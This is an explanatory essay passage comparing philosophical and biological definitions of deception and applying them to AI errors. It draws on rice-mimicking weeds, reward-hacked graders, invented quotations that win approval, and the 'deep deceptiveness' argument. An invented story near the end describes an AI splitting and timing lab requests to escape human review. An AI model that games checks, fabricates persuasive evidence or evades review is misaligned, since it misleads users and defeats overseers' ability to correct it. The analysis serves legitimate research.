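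Some proposed changes to this definition matter for AI. Thomas Carson requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim, not that they believe it is false. On his view, Michael deceives Gertrude if he convinces her that a dangerous bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is. James Mahon, who wrote the encyclopedia article, requires the false belief to rest on evidence that the deceiver brought about. A surgeon who makes Ben believe in vampires by operating on his brain doesn't deceive him, but a writer who convinces him with a book that purports to prove they exist does. By this standard, a model that overwrites the program grading its code is more like the surgeon, because it changes the verdict without offering evidence.

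Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan accept that deception can be unintentional, and they count allowing someone to remain without a true belief as deception. On that view, every missed error would deceive whoever relied on it, so calling an error deceptive would no longer distinguish a persuasive error from one missed by chance. Many philosophers use "mislead" for causing a false belief with or without intent, and reserve "deceive" for doing so intentionally.

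Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues define deception by AI systems in a way that keeps intention but refers only to behaviour, so applying it doesn't require finding mental states inside a program. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) restates the definition. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed the claim to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the claim to be false. It intends an outcome if the outcome was sufficient reason for its choice, so that it would not mind choosing differently if the outcome were certain anyway. One agent deceives another about a claim if it intentionally causes the other's decision, the other falsely believes the claim, and the deceiver doesn't believe it.

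Their example is a game in which a player is strong nine times out of ten and must defend or retreat. An opponent sees the choice but not the strength, and wants to attack only a weak player. The player earns 2 points if the opponent doesn't attack, and 1 point for doing what suits its strength, which is defending if strong and retreating if weak. In equilibrium the player always defends, and the opponent attacks only players who retreat. A weak player therefore earns 2 points by defending and 1 by retreating, but would earn 3 by retreating if the opponent never attacked. So the weak player defends in order to prevent an attack, and deceives the opponent.

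This test is harder to apply to a trained language model. If people promised to accept every answer, a finished model would go on writing the same persuasive arguments, because its parameters no longer change. But if the check had accepted every answer during training, all answers would have earned the same reward, and training would not have favoured persuasive ones. The result therefore depends on whether the agent is taken to be the finished model or the model together with its training process. Sahbane and colleagues use "agent" for a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently, which fits the model and training process together better than the finished model alone.

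### Definitions based on signals and functions

Biologists need a definition that works without complex intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the mating flashes of another genus, *Photinus*, to lure males and eat them. The philosopher Brian Skyrms defines deception by what a signal does to probabilities and by who gains from it. In *Deception* (2017), the philosophers Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte set out his account. The information that a signal m carries about a state of the world q is

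I(m, q) = log₂(P(q|m) / P(q))

A signal carries misinformation if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Suppose a reader gives an answer a 50% chance of being right, and a convincing quotation raises this to 70%. If the answer is wrong, the quotation carries about −0.74 bits of information about the true state and +0.49 bits about the false one.

Skyrms counts a signal as deceptive if it carries misinformation and senders systematically use it to benefit themselves at the receivers' expense. Misinformation alone is not enough, because honest mistakes carry it too. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* explains that the definition includes the sender's benefit in order to pick out signals that something has optimised to mislead, rather than signals that happened to mislead once.

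Artiga and Paternotte think this definition leaves out clear cases of deception. A stick insect deceives predators without sending a signal, and a predator with plenty of other prey loses nothing by missing it. White lies can help the people who believe them, and in one experiment some people told lies that left them slightly worse off but helped someone else much more. Artiga and Paternotte therefore define deception by function instead of by benefits and harms. A trait's function is the effect that explains why the trait exists. A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but its function is to pump blood, because only that explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, a state is deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation and it does so. The function can come from natural selection or from a person's intention, so the definition covers both fireflies and people who lie.

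They refined this in *Deception as Mimicry* (2023). A deceptive trait partially copies some original, and its function is to use that copying to put the receiver in the same representational state as the original would, but with false content. A representational state is any state that can be accurate or inaccurate, and need not be a sophisticated belief. The original can be a type instead of a particular thing, so a liar's sentence copies the kind of true sentence an honest person would say. A persuasive wrong answer fits this description well, since it copies what a correct answer looks like.

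Hiding the truth doesn't count as deception under the refined definition. Monarch and viceroy butterflies, for example, look alike and both taste unpleasant. A bird that sees one can't tell which species it is, but the likeness gives it no false belief. *A Functional Analysis of Human Deception* (2024) extends Artiga and Paternotte's approach to people who mislead others without intending to, and *Deception and Self-Deception* (2025) credits their earlier paper with changing its author's mind about what deception is.

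Definitions written for AI differ on the same points. Park and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, do not require a system to have literal beliefs or goals. They look for regular patterns of behaviour that tend to create false beliefs in users, and focus on patterns that result from optimising for something other than truth. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey, starts from animal signalling and keeps the condition that the system gains from the false belief. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) has the broadest definition, successfully claiming that false things are true or the reverse, which it describes as a simplification.

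### Weeds that look like rice

Barnyard grass is a common weed in rice paddies, and some of it looks very much like rice. Farmers in Asia traditionally planted and weeded their paddies by hand, and the biologist Kenneth Olsen explains in WashU's *Hiding in plain sight* that they easily found and removed weeds that stood out. Weeds that looked like rice were more likely to survive and set seed, so the resemblance spread, even though the farmers were trying to remove the weeds and the plants had no intent. In Zhejiang University's *Genomic sequencing on hardy weeds provides evidence on crop mimicry* (2019), Fan Longjiang, another of the researchers, calls this unintentional selection and compares it to domestication. Biologists call the resemblance Vavilovian mimicry, after the Russian plant geneticist Nikolai Vavilov.

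Olsen, Fan and their colleagues compared the genomes of barnyard grass plants from the Yangtze basin that resemble rice with those of plants that don't. The mimics' side shoots, or tillers, grow more upright, so their seedlings look like rice. They evolved from non-mimics as recently as about 1,000 years ago and went through a genetic bottleneck, a period when few plants passed on their genes. The parts of the genome that show signs of selection contain 87 genes that probably affect the plant's shape, including LAZY1, which controls the angle of the tillers.

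The signs of selection matter because a bottleneck can also change a population by chance, but they do not identify who or what did the selecting. The case that hand weeding did it rests on the history of rice farming and on the trait's effect on what a person sees when weeding. Springer Nature Research Communities' *Adaptation to agricultural environments via crop mimicry* describes an experimental population that was still being bred to locate the genes behind the weed's resemblance to rice.

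They also wonder whether herbicides are undoing the mimicry, since looking like rice does not protect a weed from herbicide. *Genomic insights into the evolution of Echinochloa species*, which sequenced 737 samples of barnyard grasses and related millets from 16 rice-growing countries, found several mutations that make barnyard grass resistant to herbicides. Resistant plants survive this kind of check without imitating anything. Under Artiga and Paternotte's definition, a weed that looks like rice is deceptive but one that is merely resistant is not, because a herbicide can't be misled about whether a plant is rice.

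### The argument for functional deception

The case for extending this to AI errors has three premises:

1. Some features of wrong outputs cause a check to accept them, because they make the outputs resemble correct ones.
2. Training on verdicts keeps these features, or makes them more common, because they cause acceptance.
3. A feature that persists because it produces false beliefs is deceptive, even if nothing intends it.

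Together these imply that training can make a system's errors deceptive even if the system intends nothing.

There is good evidence that some features of model answers mislead people. In Wen and colleagues' study of U-Sophistry, for instance, invented quotations led people to accept wrong answers. Defining deception by function is a choice about how to use the word, which Artiga and Paternotte justify on the grounds that it covers the cases that both scientists and ordinary speakers call deception. The argument is most open to doubt in its explanation of why a feature persists, because a feature may be common in a trained model for reasons unrelated to misleading anyone.

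One way to test whether a feature spread because it fooled a check is to compare training with that check to training with one the feature can't fool. In the arithmetic experiments by Egashira and colleagues, the "python" trigger is a clear case, because a perfect check would have discouraged the answers that contained it. The "Certainly" trigger is less clear, since it spread mostly in front of correct working. In Zhang's experiment, leaky and stronger tests produced almost equally good models, so few, if any, of the models' errors arose because they could pass the leaky tests.

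### Three kinds of missed error

Suppose a model makes a mistake, a filter misses it and a user believes the answer. The feature that got the mistake past the filter was there before anyone applied the filter, so its effect on the filter doesn't explain why it exists. Artiga and Paternotte discuss a similar case, in which a sudden mutation makes some animals misuse an existing signal. They would call this misuse a collective error, because it has not spread through its effect on others. They also point out that when a capuchin monkey gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks a predator is near, the call misinforms other monkeys, but that isn't its function. Capuchins sometimes give false alarm calls to distract dominant monkeys from food, and those calls are deceptive.

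However, a missed error may have origins that predate the filter. Language models learn from human writing, and people wrote some of it to mislead. A phrase in a fraudulent advertisement had a deceptive function for the person who first wrote it, but it is unclear whether the phrase keeps that function when a model reproduces it.

With resampling, the user sees a particular wrong answer because it passed the check. This link is stronger than with a single filter, since the software would have replaced the answer if the check had rejected it. But nothing copies the features that helped it pass into later answers. Similarly, if farmers weeded a rice field thoroughly but bought new seed from the same supplier every year, the surviving weeds in any one year would look more like rice than the weeds they pulled up, but the weeds would not come to resemble rice over the years. Resampled errors therefore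 don't qualify as functionally deceptive, unless a developer trains the next model on the accepted answers.

Errors that training has reinforced can be deceptive without intent, because training carries successful features forward. This applies only if the features spread by making wrong answers look right. An error does not count as deceptive if training just happened to reinforce it once, or if it remains as common as it would be with a perfect check.

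A few hundred training steps could be enough to give a feature a function on Peter Godfrey-Smith's "modern history" view, in which a trait's function is the effect that explains why selection has kept it recently. Each step favours the features that the check accepts. Artiga and Paternotte adopt this view to answer the objection that animals' deceptive traits may never last, because their victims keep learning to detect them. On this view, a trait doesn't have to be permanent or present in the whole population to have a function.

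The other definitions classify these errors differently.

| What makes something deceptive | Slipped through one filter | Chosen by resampling | Reinforced by training |
|---|---|---|---|
| It causes a false belief | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Someone intends to cause a belief they know is false | No | No | Only if the model has intentions |
| It misinforms, and systematically benefits the sender and harms the receiver | No | Unclear, since the model gains nothing | Yes, if reward counts as a benefit |
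| It belongs to a regular pattern that creates false beliefs and comes from optimising for something other than truth | No | Yes, if the system includes the resampling software | Yes |
| Its function is to cause false beliefs | No | No | Yes, if its features persist because they mislead |

### Objections

Under the functional definition, a trait is deceptive if it succeeds by causing a false belief, even if selection doesn't reward falsehood itself. Natural selection favours stick insects that birds don't eat, and the insects avoid being eaten because birds mistake them for twigs. Similarly, a persuasive feature can have the function of misleading, even though training rewards an answer for passing and has no separate reward for being false.

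The comparison is imperfect, though, because a bird that takes a stick insect for a twig is always wrong. A confident tone or a neat quotation often accompanies a correct answer, and a reader who believes that answer has a true belief. These features also produce false beliefs, but training may have kept them mainly for the true ones.

A feature's success can be divided into the part that comes from helping right answers pass and the part that comes from helping wrong ones pass. Suppose that half of a model's answers are right, and that adding quotations raises the pass rate of right answers from 60% to 90% and that of wrong answers from 20% to 30%. The overall pass rate rises by 20 points, 15 of which come from right answers, so quotations spread mostly because they help the check to identify right answers. If quotations instead raised the pass rate of right answers from 85% to 90% and that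 of wrong answers from 20% to 65%, wrong answers would account for nine-tenths of the gain. Functional deception is therefore a matter of degree, and a developer could estimate it by adding the feature to some right and wrong answers, removing it from others, and measuring how the pass rates change.

Definitions based on information have a related problem. A signal that doesn't completely identify the situation raises the probability of some states that aren't the case. Critics have pointed out that perfectly cooperative signalling can then count as deceptive under Skyrms's definition. Artiga and Paternotte avoid this by requiring false content, but they leave it to other theories to say exactly what gives a state its content. The content of an AI answer is usually clear enough, because a reader who accepts the answer believes that it is right.

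Another objection is that the system produces its answers without regard to the truth. In *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguishes the liar, who must track the truth to hide it, from the bullshitter, who says whatever suits his purpose, whether or not it is true. A model that writes persuasive arguments for both right and wrong answers looks more like the bullshitter.

Bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, may well be the better comparison, but indifference doesn't rule out deception. Michael didn't care whether the bridge was safe, and he still deceived Gertrude on Carson's definition. Ward's definition also requires only that the deceiver doesn't believe the claim. Park and colleagues focus on cases in which a system optimises for something other than truth, which is close to indifference. Frankfurt's term concerns a speaker's attitude, whereas function concerns how a feature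 came to be there, so both could apply to the same answer. Even calling a language model "indifferent" may attribute too much to it, since a bullshitter is a person who wants something from an audience.

It is also unclear who benefits from a model's misleading answer. A weed that looks like rice survives and leaves seeds, but a model does not obviously gain anything from a higher reward. The developer may gain if users like the product, but it did not produce the answer and may not want it. Skyrms's account and the 2025 survey require deception to benefit the sender, so applying them to a model means deciding whether reinforcement is a benefit. On the reading in *Maybe Lying Can't Exist*, it could be, because the benefit requirement is meant to show that something has optimised the signal to mislead, and reinforcement is a form of optimisation. Artiga and Paternotte avoid the question by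 dropping the requirement, but their evidence for doing so comes from human lies. They found no real case in nature where deception harmed the deceiver or benefited both sides, and had to invent examples.

A less common objection is that the errors may have been selected to deceive the check rather than people. In Wen and colleagues' question-answering experiment, the check that shaped the arguments was a reward model, and the people who accepted the wrong answers saw them only later. An orchid that looks like a female bee evolved to fool male bees, and if it also fools a botanist, that is a side effect. Likewise, the persuasive arguments succeeded in training because of their effect on the reward model, so strictly speaking their function was to fool the reward model. They had the function of deceiving people only to the extent that the reward model had learned from people to score highly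 the things that impress them. That extent varies between experiments. Refusals that fool only language-model judges, like those in Liu and colleagues' experiments, do not have the function of fooling people.

This objection also raises the question of whether a check can be deceived at all. Under the traditional definition, only something that can have beliefs can be deceived, and a set of tests has none. Artiga and Paternotte answer a similar question about bacteria by saying that bacteria may have a minimal form of cognition, and that if they don't, their interactions only resemble deception. A language-model judge that writes out reasons for its verdict is a more plausible candidate for having representational states than a set of tests. If a program exploits a gap in the tests, it seems more accurate to say that it passes them and that a person who trusts the result forms a false belief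 than to say that the tests were deceived.

### Deception that training did not select

The functional argument covers features that spread because they mislead. Another argument in AI safety, known as deep deceptiveness, concerns systems that might mislead people even if training had never rewarded it. If misleading its operators would help a system reach its goals, it will tend to discover this and use it if it is good at solving problems. Training can penalise outputs that look deceptive, and perhaps the lines of thought that lead to them, but penalising general methods of solving problems would make the system less capable.

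In an invented story, an AI system sends instructions for experiments to a biology laboratory and notices that long instructions cause long delays. The delays occur because people review long instructions, but the system's training stops any thought about avoiding review, and it treats the delays as a technical problem. When it notices that its reasoning keeps stalling, it tries a method that has often worked before, translating the problem into an abstract network and searching for a solution there. The solution it finds is to wait for a certain weekday and send about a dozen small requests first. This avoids close review, although no single step involved a deceptive thought. The trained safeguard never triggered because it did not detect the problem in its abstract form.

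The story's author calls its details implausible and warns against treating deception as the central issue, since deception is only one example of a broader problem. No experiment described here tests the story, but it does show a limit of the functional definition. Training kept each method because it was generally useful, so misleading the operators was not the function of any of them. Ward's definition fits better, because the system chose its timing to influence the operators and would have had no reason to do so if they had approved everything immediately. But the operators may only have looked less carefully, without acquiring a false belief, in which case the system evaded a check and did not deceive them.

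The two arguments differ on whether developers can expect warning signs. If training gradually makes persuasive errors more common, developers can find them by comparing the model at different stages. If a system instead combines harmless skills in a new way, there may be nothing to find beforehand. Proponents of the second argument see two solutions, both difficult. Developers could build a system whose goals deception would not serve, or ensure that it never combines its methods in a way that exploits the advantage deception offers.

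### What the label changes

The definition of deception affects where developers look for it. If deception requires intention, they have reason to search a model's activations for signs that it knows an answer is wrong, as Wen and colleagues did without success. If deception is a matter of function, a model may contain no such sign, and developers would look at its training history and how people respond to its answers. They would compare how often people accept the same wrong answers before and after training, and test whether the features that changed increase acceptance of wrong answers more than of right ones.

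Whether such errors count as deceptive also affects which remedies make sense. In the game about strong and weak players, Sahbane and colleagues trained the player in a version where its choice could not influence the opponent, and it learned to be honest. The same method taught the player nothing in another game, where it could earn points only by advising the opponent. A second method, shielding, checked each new policy for deception and kept the last safe one if the new policy failed. It produced the best honest policy in both games, but it needed a safe policy to start from and tested every possible situation in games where the researchers knew the truth. No such test exists for answers that people can't judge reliably. Removing the influence is not an option in RLHF either, because people's approval is the training signal.

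*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) proposes to define deception by AI as an intentional act that creates a false or misleading impression of the system's goals, capabilities, operations or effects. The system must aim to distort a user's understanding, preferences or behaviour in a way that is likely to cause significant harm. The proposal also discusses systems that earned positive feedback by making it look as though they had completed a task. A regulator would have to prove that such a system acted intentionally before the definition applied. An invented quotation about economics would probably fall outside the definition anyway, because it gives a false impression of economics, not of the system.

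*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) describes the same gap for manipulation. Accounts that require an intention to trick someone work well when a person uses AI as a tool, but people generally think that AI systems themselves lack intentions. The paper suggests that manipulation that emerges without intention may be a much greater threat than deliberate misuse. A rule based on effects would cover such manipulation, but if it covered every false belief, it would also apply to ordinary mistakes. A rule based on function would fall between rules based on intention and rules based on effects, but a regulator could establish function only with access to training records that outsiders rarely see.

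Using "deceptive" loosely can also confuse developers. The word suggests a system with a plan, like the scheming agents that safety assessments try to rule out. A developer who reads that a model is deceptive may look for a hidden objective when the cause is a flawed reward, or find no hidden objective and conclude that nothing is wrong. "Misleading" is a safer word when nobody has studied how the error arose. The origin of an error doesn't help a user decide whether to trust an answer, because the same wrong sentence is equally convincing however it arose. It matters to the developer, who can correct an accidental error once but will keep getting a reinforced one for as long as training uses the same check.
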